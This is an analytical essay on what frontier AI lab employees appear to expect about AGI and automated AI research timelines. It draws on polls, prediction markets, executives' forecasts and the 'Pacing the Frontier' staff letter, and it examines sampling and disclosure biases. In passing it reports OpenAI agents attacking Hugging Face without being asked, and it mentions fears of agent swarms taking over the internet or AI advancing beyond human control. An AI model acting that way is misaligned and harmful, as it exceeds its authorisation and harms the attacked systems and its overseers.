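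Three anonymous polls sometimes come up in discussions of what insiders think. None of them sampled frontier lab staff.

The largest anonymous poll covered here took place at Cerebral Valley, an AI industry conference in San Francisco, in 2025. Heath's *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* reports that more than 300 attendees answered. Most were founders of AI companies, followed by investors, then other industry professionals and journalists. Speakers included an Anthropic executive and a co-founder of xAI, so a few lab staff may have answered, but there is no separate count of them. According to Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI*, the hosts polled the audience in advance for a quiz game on stage.

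Under an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent committee of experts is to declare when AGI has arrived. For the question about AGI, attendees guessed the year of that declaration, and the top answer was 2030. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 might still say 2030 if they thought the committee would be slow or the companies would argue over the criteria. Heath reads the answer as a sign of little faith in near-term progress, but acknowledges this complication.

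The top answer is also just the year named most often, not the median, so most people could have expected a later date. For example, 2030 could have come first with 25% of answers even if 15% of people had named earlier years and 60% various later ones. People tend to guess round numbers, too. The organizers showed median answers for revenue and company values, and a median would have been better here as well.

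METR works closely with frontier labs but doesn't train frontier models, so its employees aren't lab staff. Jurkovic, who was an intern there, polled them and found that more than half had a median AGI forecast before the end of 2030. AGI here meant AI that could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Jurkovic guessed that the true share with medians before 2030 was around 80%, but warned that the method "wasn't super robust".

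METR's employees have early timelines, but they also reported the smallest productivity gains of any group in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers. People can have early timelines without feeling that AI has transformed their own work. METR's employees may base their timelines more on measurements of how fast models improve.

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, surveyed its own staff in April 2023. Of the 23 who responded, 18 gave a forecast for AGI. They each drew a full probability curve instead of naming one year, which makes this poll better designed than most of the larger ones. Individual medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, with clusters around 2030 and 2035. The typical respondent saw a 25% chance that AGI would come after 2039. Staff largely agreed, in the sense that their medians were close together relative to each person's uncertainty.

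However, the respondents probably started from the same number, which may explain why they agreed. The survey used an AGI question from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users had a median of 2031. Conjecture was also founded by people who expected AGI soon, and it presumably attracted employees who thought the same. One reader of the results argued that the survey would have looked much the same whether or not AGI was close, and that similar answers from Facebook's AI staff would have been much stronger evidence.

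### Forecasting sites and prediction markets

Metaculus collects forecasts from its users and combines them into a community median. In a prediction market, people instead trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, traders collectively treat the event as roughly 30% likely. Polymarket uses real money, while Manifold is known for play-money markets.

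Lab staff can use forecasting platforms under a pseudonym, but even if they did, the community median would hardly reflect their views. Suppose 1,000 users have forecast the arrival of AGI, and 20 lab employees join and all give earlier dates than everyone else. The new median would be at about the 49th percentile of the original forecasts. Because a few extreme answers barely move the median, it also hides the views of a small group that knows more than the others.

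A market price is easier for a few people to move, because someone with enough money can keep buying. The price also doesn't show who bought or why. If a contract on automated AI research rises from 30 to 40 cents, the buyer might be a lab employee who saw an impressive new model or a wealthy enthusiast who read a blog post. Like a single median, a price can't show how much people disagree.

People with inside knowledge seem to trade on these markets. In early 2026, OpenAI told staff it had fired an employee for using confidential company information on sites such as Polymarket, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report. OpenAI said its policies forbid employees from using such information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". It didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

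Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, another digest of the Wired report, adds that the financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions from 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI-related events since March 2023. The company looked for signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets. Lucky or reckless outsiders can also show these signs.

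The largest known sum involves a Google software engineer, whom US prosecutors charged in May 2026 with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). The bets were on search trends, not AI timelines. By June, prediction market companies were trying to curb insider trading, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

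Insiders have more reason to bet on near-term events such as product launches than on AGI. If a lab employee thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of happening within four years and the market price implies 50%, a contract that costs 50 cents is worth 60 cents on average. That is an expected profit of 20%, but over four years it comes to less than 5% a year. The same advantage on a product launch next month would earn 20% in a month, and the employee would probably be much surer of the answer. Market prices are therefore more likely to reflect inside information about upcoming releases than about long-term milestones such as AGI.

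Company rules make the long-term markets even less informative. OpenAI's policy, as quoted, covers confidential information rather than opinions, but a researcher who has seen unreleased models can't easily prove that a bet on automated AI research relied only on public knowledge. Forecasting for no money on Metaculus carries less risk, although a detailed explanation of the forecast could still reveal confidential information.

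Knowing exactly what a lab has built might not help much with questions about milestones. In October 2026, FutureSearch, an online forecasting service, estimated a 43% chance that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI had publicly announced the system the month before, and most of the doubt was about whether it counted as "autonomous" under the question's strict wording. An OpenAI employee who used the system every day would know how much help it needed, but might be no better than anyone else at guessing how a judge would interpret that word.

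## Public statements by named staff and joint letters

Lab staff are hard to identify on forecasting sites. Public statements come with a name and an employer, but each speaker chooses the milestone, wording and occasion. The table lists prominent statements since October 2025, with each person's role at the time. "Possibility" means the speaker said something could happen without saying how likely it was.

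| Date | Speaker | Milestone | Timing | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025, repeated Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | Company target |
| Oct 2025 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, OpenAI | Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) | Within ten years | Possibility |
| Oct 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | AGI | About ten years | Personal forecast |
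| Nov 2025 | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, head of Safe Superintelligence | AI that learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | 5 to 20 years | Personal forecast |
| Late 2025 | Jared Kaplan, co-founder, Anthropic | A decision on whether to let AI train itself | 2027 to 2030 | Personal forecast |
| Jan 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | AI builds the next generation of AI autonomously | 1 to 2 years | Possibility |
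| May 2026 | Jack Clark, co-founder, Anthropic | A frontier model able to train its successor autonomously | 30% by end of 2027, about 60% by end of 2028 | Probability |
| June 2026 | Demis Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | AGI | 3 to 5 years | Personal forecast |
| July 2026 | Michael Tontchev, staff engineer, Meta | Superhuman AI | 3 to 10 years | Personal forecast |
| Oct 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2 to 3 years | Personal forecast |

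Only Clark gave probabilities. Tontchev is the only current employee in the table who isn't an executive or a co-founder.

### The March 2028 target

Altman announced OpenAI's target in a livestream in October 2025. "We may totally fail at this goal," he said, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

A target differs from a forecast because managers also use it to assign staff and computing power to projects, and they may prefer a slightly overambitious date for that purpose.

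In September 2026, after nearly a year of very fast progress, OpenAI repeated the same month. A forecast would normally have moved at least a little in that time, as Hassabis's did, but a company can keep a target unchanged because changing it would mean changing its plans.

OpenAI also decides what counts as success. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as wanting to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, a digest of a TechCrunch article, reports that the company then meant a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". In September 2026 OpenAI instead described a researcher that can work "under human supervision". One system could fit both descriptions, but the newer description leaves more room for people to correct the system's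 work. OpenAI used its own measurements when it announced that it had met its research intern goal, and it could do the same in 2028.

OpenAI might miss its target date for the automated researcher on purpose, because it has promised to slow or stop development of systems that it can't make safe enough. Pachocki wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A delay for safety reasons wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone at OpenAI had overestimated the technology.

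We can infer that OpenAI's leaders consider their March 2028 target feasible, but not whether they put the chance at 30% or 80%. The target is not evidence of what the rest of the staff expect.

### Clark's 60%

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimated about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its successor autonomously. Clark didn't expect this in 2026 and put the chance for 2027 at 30%.

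Clark argues that AI advances mostly through engineering. Researchers take a working system, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI is getting good at this kind of work. In one of Anthropic's tests, models must speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, AI systems fine-tuned small models to raise their benchmark scores and achieved about half the improvement that human researchers did.

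Clark didn't expect full automation sooner mainly because research also needs some creativity, which AI had yet to show in a major way. If full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental flaw and that people will have to invent something new.

We can turn these figures into a rough distribution:

- 30% by the end of 2027
- 30% during 2028
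- 40% later or never

If the probability rises evenly through 2028, Clark's median forecast is around the end of August 2028. But the remaining 40% of the probability could be spread over decades, since nobody knows how long the missing invention would take.

Clark writes that the forecast is based mainly on public information, such as research papers and products. This makes the argument easy for outsiders to check, but it also makes the 60% figure weak evidence of anything only Anthropic's staff know.

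Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) changed the milestone slightly, reporting a more than 60% chance of a model "fully training its successor" by the end of 2028. In the essay, the model only has to be *able* to do this.

That summer, Clark, in *Import AI 467*, described new research as a "somewhat bearish signal" for short timelines. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public. The papers' authors graded the results like conference submissions and rejected both. The model handled the engineering, but it committed to a few ideas too early and struggled to abandon the bad ones. Two papers are a very small sample, and in the same issue Clark covered ten open problems in mathematics and computer science that an OpenAI model had solved. People had chosen those problems in advance, so Clark still wondered whether AI could come up with good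 questions of its own.

### Two dates in 2028

OpenAI's target and Clark's forecast can seem to conflict. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by the end of March 2028. If the probability rises evenly, the forecast from Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's main rival, implies only about a 38% chance of full automation by then.

The two statements describe different milestones. OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision, and people could still set research priorities and decide which results to act on. Clark's model would have to produce its successor with no human involvement. One person could consistently give OpenAI's milestone a 70% chance by March 2028 and Clark's a 38% chance. The estimates would be inconsistent only if OpenAI's milestone had the lower chance, since a system that meets Clark's standard could presumably also work under supervision.

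### Amodei and Kaplan

Amodei's clearest statement about automated research is in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building the next generation. That range, January 2027 to January 2028, is earlier than Clark's median. However, someone who puts the chance at 30% by the end of 2027, as Clark does, could also say that it might be only two years away.

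By September, Amodei thought recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The essay also mentions a period of 6 to 12 months, but this refers to the risk that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked, and Amodei worried about what more capable agents could do.

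Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, compares this warning with one from Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, who expected AI's capabilities to become "quite scary" within six months to a year. Ma also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. None of these statements is a forecast of when AI will automate research. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous next year might still expect people to direct research for another ten years, because hacking into computers and deciding what to study are very different skills.

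In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later called for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such laws could affect the timeline itself and, if they worked, could widen the gap between what AI can do and what companies let it do.

Kaplan's dates are also partly about what people will choose. Briefly's *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment* reports that Kaplan expects humanity to decide sometime from 2027 to 2030 whether to let AI models train themselves. People might decide against it, or decide well before the technology is ready. Kaplan also predicted that AI would be able to do most white-collar work within two to three years, which is closer to a capability forecast but not specific to AI research.

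### Hassabis's changing forecast

Hassabis brought his predicted date for AGI forward during 2026. He said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October that it was two to three years away, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). Between June and October, the middle of his range moved 14 months earlier, from June 2030 to about April 2029.

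Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala writes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, which suggests a much higher standard than ordinary AI research requires. Automated AI researchers could arrive well before such a system, as they could under LEAP's definition of AGI.

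Hassabis has been more cautious than these dates suggest. In May, he said that the labs were seeing only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive, as quoted in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told CMSWire that getting AI to learn continuously was a problem that "has not been cracked yet". In a January interview summarized in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he called Elon Musk's talk of a singularity "very premature". But five months later, in a talk published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he thought people would look back and see that they had been standing in the "foothills" of the singularity.

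### Slower forecasts

The best-known slower forecasts come from former lab staff. Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. AI agents still had several serious weaknesses, such as being unable to remember what people taught them, and Karpathy expected fixing them all to take about ten years.

A month later, Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel that AI that can learn as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. Sutskever thought that models at the time generalized far worse than people, performing poorly in situations unlike those in their training.

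Both interviews are more than a year old, and at least one speaker, Karpathy, changed their view of coding agents soon afterwards. Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that agents had gone from doing about 20% of the coding in November to about 80% in December. That doesn't prove that Karpathy's AGI forecast changed too, but treating "a decade" as a current view would be a mistake.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that today's large language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. He objects to the method more than to any particular date. According to Stellar Moments, Hassabis called it "clearly wrong" to claim that transformers, the design behind these models, are a dead end.

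The two camps' views are closer than their predicted dates suggest. Karpathy and Hassabis both named continual learning as an unsolved problem, so much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to solve. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also gives skeptics such as LeCun a substantial chance of being right, since his remaining 40% covers the case in which the current approach isn't enough.

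Current staff below the executive level rarely express such doubts under their own names. For example, the lab researchers who expressed them in interviews by Field and colleagues were anonymous. The largest collection of signed opinions from ordinary lab staff is a joint letter.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of frontier AI companies published the short statement *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

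Only one sentence in the letter is directly about timelines: "The world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research." It gives no date and describes the companies' beliefs rather than the signers'. The signers do say there is "a real risk" that AI progress speeds up beyond human understanding or control.

On the day of publication, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signers in a copy of the list also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Nearly half (533) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi pointed out that xAI was absent.

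The list grew more slowly after that. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives 1,273 signers on 30 July. The software developer Simon Willison gives 1,324, and Clark gives about 1,337. On 4 August, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) put the number above 1,300 in *STATEMENT*. About 85% of the 1,337 had signed by the end of the first day, so the organizers had probably collected most of the signatures in advance.

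thezvi also quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening. Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn, where former employees and contractors can still appear as staff. The last column below instead uses Anthropic's September headcount of 5,300 and, for OpenAI, a range from 4,500 in March to the planned 8,000.

| Company | Signers | LinkedIn headcount | Share of staff | Share with other headcounts |
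|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4.4 to 7.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No other headcount |

Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which probably explains why these numbers are a little higher than akrolsmir's. The Google figure is less reliable because Trask included signers from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, but divided by DeepMind's headcount alone. Meta's 62 signers are well below 1% of its staff.

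Even at Anthropic, only about one employee in ten had signed. The signers also included non-researchers, such as a recruiter at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta.

### Dates in the comments

Seventy of the 1,134 signers left a public comment. None gave a probability, and only six mentioned a time period when discussing AI's future development or risks.

| Commenter | Employer | Period | What it refers to |
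|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Tontchev | Meta | 3 to 10 years | Arrival of superhuman AI |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | 2 years | "Many experts" consider an intelligence explosion plausible by then |
| Dawn Song | Meta | A few years | "Many researchers" consider recursive self-improvement plausible by then |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | A couple of years | Faster AI research could make the pace of progress dangerous |
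| Mathieu Lariviere | Meta | 5 years | Critical window for reducing the risks |
| Anonymous | Anthropic | 2 or 4 years | Debate in the companies about when AI will advance itself beyond human control |

Only Tontchev gave a personal forecast of when AI will reach a milestone. Wolfe and Song reported what other people find plausible. Tontchev described 3 to 10 years as "very soon", but most of that range is later than Hassabis's October forecast for AGI.

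The anonymous Anthropic employee made the strongest claim about insiders, writing that politicians and other outsiders don't realize the debate inside the companies is about whether AI will advance itself past human control "in two years or four". If that were true of lab staff in general, nearly all of them would expect this to happen between 2028 and 2030.

The comment is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, though. Some of the current lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected gradual change, or thought that automated research might not matter much. The interviews took place about a year before the letter, so opinion may have shifted since. But the comment could just as well describe only the people this employee usually talks to, and the employee was trying to persuade readers that the problem is urgent.

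Other comments don't include dates. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at Anthropic, wrote that the company's models do more of the work every month and was unsure "if or where it tops out". Hadfield didn't think AI was yet advancing dangerously fast. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, no longer writes code and thought AI development might eventually involve almost no human input, but called this only a possibility.

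Three commenters were surprised by recent progress. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic found it much faster than expected a year earlier, Matthew Rahtz of Google called it a shock, and Stephanie Chan, also of Google, had been surprised repeatedly despite updating their predictions. All three have probably brought their forecasts forward, but we don't know their earlier forecasts, so we can't say whether they moved, for example, from 2032 to 2029 or from 2050 to 2040.

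### What a signature shows about timelines

thezvi considers the letter unmistakable evidence that many employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of the consequences. The comments show that this is true of some signers. The signatures alone show less, for a reason that thezvi also gives: the wording allowed people to sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

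A person with a fairly late timeline could have good reasons to sign. Suppose someone gives automated AI research a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2045. If international agreements and ways to check compliance take five years to develop, that 10% chance may be enough to justify starting now. Google's Danny Sawyer signed even though pacing could do more harm than good, arguing that a planned attempt would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis.

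Sutskever may be a signer who gave a wide range of dates. Clark lists the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence among the signers, and Sutskever held that position when he gave his forecast of 5 to 20 years.

Not signing the letter doesn't imply late timelines either. In Anthropic's poll, held two weeks after the letter came out, about 1,214 employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, if all the respondents answered that question. Anthropic had 533 signers on akrolsmir's list. Even if all of the roughly 200 people who signed over the following days also worked there, the total would be about 736. So at least 478 employees expected AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030 but hadn't signed. If only 1,093 people answered the question, that minimum would be about 259.

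Company support also makes the signatures harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed were mostly publicly agreeing with their employers, which takes less conviction than contradicting them. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been wary of speaking publicly or never seen the letter.

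Few of the signers are likely to be sure that AI won't automate research before 2060, since someone who was sure of that would have little reason to ask for these tools now.

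## Who joins, who answers and who speaks

Outsiders can learn a lab employee's view only if that person has joined the lab and stayed there. They usually learn it when the employee accepts a researcher's invitation to take a survey, or when the employee speaks in public and a journalist quotes them. People with early timelines may be more likely than others to get through some of these steps and less likely to get through others.

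Small differences multiply across stages. Suppose people with early timelines are 1.5 times as likely as people with late ones to join a lab, to stay, to speak publicly and to be quoted by a journalist when they do. Since 1.5⁴ is about 5, a population split equally between the two views would produce about five quotations from people with early timelines for every one from people with late timelines.

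Who joins a lab and who stays affect the actual mix of views among staff, so even a perfect survey would reflect those effects. They mislead only people who treat staff as neutral judges of when AI will reach a milestone. The other steps, such as who answers surveys and who speaks publicly, can make published accounts of staff opinion inaccurate.

### Who joins

People who expect AI to transform the world soon have an unusually good reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this reasoning to the whole field. It argues that a person's forecast depends partly on what they know and partly on other things, such as general optimism, and that optimists are more likely to enter AI research.

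The effect can be large even if staff learn nothing about timelines at the lab. Suppose 200 of 1,000 qualified engineers expect automated AI researchers by 2030. If a lab employs 10% of those 200 and 2% of the other 800, it has 20 people with early timelines and 16 with later ones. So 56% of its staff expect the milestone by 2030, compared with 20% of the engineers it could have hired.

AI Impacts looked for this bias in a collection of public AI predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. People who worked on AGI gave a median date about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts treats this gap as a rough upper limit on the bias, because part of it might reflect AGI researchers' greater knowledge. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates still, though there were few of them. They had no special access to AI systems, which suggests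 that people can predict early dates without inside knowledge.

Joining a lab is probably weaker evidence of a person's timeline now than it once was. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a workforce that includes true believers, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible) and "IPO hopefuls". Someone who joins for the shares only has to believe the company will make money. Some people with very short timelines refuse to work at a lab because they think it is building something dangerous.

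Hiring can also shift a lab's median timeline for reasons unrelated to attitudes to AI companies. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) describes a survey of machine-learning researchers in which those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in about 74. If a lab began recruiting from different universities, its median might move by years.

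### Who stays

Some staff leave because they fear what is coming. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the company was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, and suspected that other safety researchers had resigned for similar reasons. If his guess about their motives is right, the resignations left OpenAI's remaining staff with a slightly later median forecast for AGI.

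Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is a clearer case. Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that they had worked there for four months and that employees own none of their shares outright until they have stayed for six. Most people would probably have waited the other two months. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their labs for years, and had presumably received their shares. Pay can therefore keep worried people in the staff statistics long after they start thinking about leaving.

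The four former lab researchers in the study by Field and colleagues had mixed views, which suggests that doubters leave too. If both the most frightened and the most skeptical people leave, the median might hardly move, but the remaining staff would agree with each other more than the original hires did.

Anthropic's stock listing may soon test how much staff opinion depends on who stays. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026). Some employees may have stayed mainly to sell their shares. If they leave once they can sell, staff opinion could change without anyone changing their mind.

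### Who gets asked and who answers

The interview studies show that outside researchers mostly recruit people who already take automated research seriously, which probably biases their samples toward early timelines. A lab that polls its own staff can avoid this bias by inviting everyone.

AI Impacts' 2015 page *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect less bias in surveys than in public statements. Answering a survey takes little effort and is usually anonymous, so people don't need a strong opinion to take part. They also tend to agree to take part before seeing the questions.

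Lab staff get less of this protection. People invited to a poll about the future of AI know its subject, so they can decide whether to answer based on how they feel about it. Employees may also worry about revealing something confidential to an outsider. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview, and lab employees were less than half as likely as others to join LEAP.

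The direction of this bias is unclear. Enthusiasts like talking about timelines, which would make the reported timelines too short. But the people with the most confidential information have the most reason to decline, and if what they have seen is impressive, their absence makes the reported timelines too long. At Anthropic, where about three-quarters of employees didn't answer the August poll, even a modest difference between those who answered and those who didn't could reverse a result close to 50%.

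### Who speaks

People tend to say things they think others don't already believe. AI Impacts gives the example that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though most people probably don't think it works. By itself, this habit should lead people to publish both very early and very late AI predictions.

People with early timelines are more likely to state them. Somebody who expects human-level AI in ten years will probably worry about it more than somebody who expects it in a hundred, and so talk about it more. People with late timelines may also have nothing to say about human-level AI in the period under discussion. AI Impacts imagines ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the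 books will find only early ones.

AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the statements gave earlier median dates, by less than a decade. It calls the comparison rough and didn't control for most other differences. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had also found later dates in surveys, but AI Impacts gives that result little weight because all their survey data came from 1973, while most of the statements they used were much more recent.

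An error of a few years matters much more now, when people at the labs argue about whether a milestone will arrive in 2028 or 2032, than it did when typical forecasts were decades away.

The public record could misrepresent a lab's views if some staff are more willing to speak than others. Suppose that at a lab with 1,000 employees, 30% expect some milestone by 2028, 40% expect it between 2029 and 2032, and 30% expect it later. If people with earlier dates are more willing to speak publicly, the record could overrepresent early dates, and it could overrepresent later dates if the speaking rates are reversed.

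| Expected date | Staff | Case 1: share who speak | Speakers | Share of public record | Case 2: share who speak | Speakers | Share of public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 54% | 2% | 6 | 11% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 400 | 5% | 20 | 36% | 5% | 20 | 36% |
| After 2032 | 300 | 2% | 6 | 11% | 10% | 30 | 54% |

In the first case, someone who reads every public statement will conclude that most staff expect the milestone by 2028, although only 30% do. In the second, the same reader will conclude that most staff expect it after 2032. In both cases, the true median is between 2029 and 2032.

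Collecting more statements doesn't help. If everyone became twice as likely to speak, there would be 112 speakers instead of 56, and the percentages would stay the same.

Anyone who knew the speaking rates could undo the distortion by dividing each group's number of speakers by its rate. In the first case, 6 speakers divided by 2% gives the correct 300 people. A lab could estimate the rates by adding the question "Have you given a timeline in public in the past year?" to an anonymous staff poll. The correction would still be imprecise for groups that rarely speak publicly, since one extra speaker with a late date would add 50 people to the estimate.

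The people who speak out are sometimes representative. Grace wrote that it is hard to tell from voiced opinion whether one is hearing a loud minority or the "vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". At the time, concern about AI risk seemed to be spreading among researchers, and the survey confirmed that it was widespread. Two-thirds of respondents considered a standard argument about the danger at least moderately important.

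Grace also found that researchers underestimated how much they disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. Their forecasts varied widely, but more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. So an employee may sincerely but wrongly say that everyone at the lab expects automated research within a few years.

### Shares, lawyers and company messaging

Lab employees who own shares benefit when investors believe that AI will soon do valuable work, which gives them a reason to mention early dates. Coxon told Mills that they had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, however, and so still had some financial interest.

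But alarming forecasts can also cost a company money. Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering documents that its position on AI safety could lead to "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Moreno had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). He was objecting to warnings of danger rather than to dates, but a warning sounds urgent mainly when the date is close. An employee who wants to protect the company could reasonably keep quiet about a 2028 forecast.

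Companies can also encourage early dates while discouraging talk of danger. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the thezvi blog, that Anthropic plays down the risks in its filing while presenting recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and as necessary to avoid losing to its rivals. Staff who repeated this message would sound confident that automated research is coming and fairly relaxed about the consequences.

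Confidentiality agreements affect both the forecasts people can give and the reasons they can offer for them. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in a June 2024 open letter that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who disclose risk-related secrets after other channels have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer noted that the signers offered few details.

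An employee under a confidentiality agreement might be free to say "2028" but not to describe the unreleased model that prompted the forecast. Without that reason, the forecast sounds like any other guess, and the employee may decide not to share it. The same would be true of an employee who expects a late date because an important internal project has failed. Confidentiality can therefore keep some of the best-informed forecasts, both early and late, from becoming public.

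Securities law added another restriction in 2026. Companies selling shares must observe a "quiet period", when the US securities regulator, the SEC, requires them to be careful about anything that could count as an offer. It lasts at least from the filing of a registration statement until SEC staff declare it effective. The SEC and the courts interpret "offer" broadly, though companies may still publish factual business information. Upbeat comments about how fast a company or its sector is growing can count as an offer, according to the legal website Securities Lawyer 101 (2026). Lawyers therefore advise companies to limit what employees say to the press and on social media, as in freewritings.law's *IPOs, Follow-On Offerings, Road Shows* (2018).

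Anthropic filed its registration statement confidentially on 1 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and publicly on 26 October, the date on its *Form S-1* (2026). Its staff therefore spent most of the summer and fall under these restrictions. Cautious lawyers would probably worry more about early forecasts than late ones, because "We'll have automated researchers by 2028" sounds more like a sales pitch than "we won't have them until 2045".

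The rules didn't silence everyone. During those months, Amodei published long essays on AI's future, more than 500 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic released its staff survey. Still, anyone comparing public statements by Anthropic and OpenAI staff that summer could mistake legal caution for a difference of opinion.

Some people also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. Field and colleagues heard that raising an intelligence explosion can make someone look foolish in academia, and predicting a date as late as 2050 may do the same at a lab whose leaders constantly talk about timelines. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter. People whose employers disagree with them presumably find it even harder to speak under their own names.

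### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

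OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the specific violations. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

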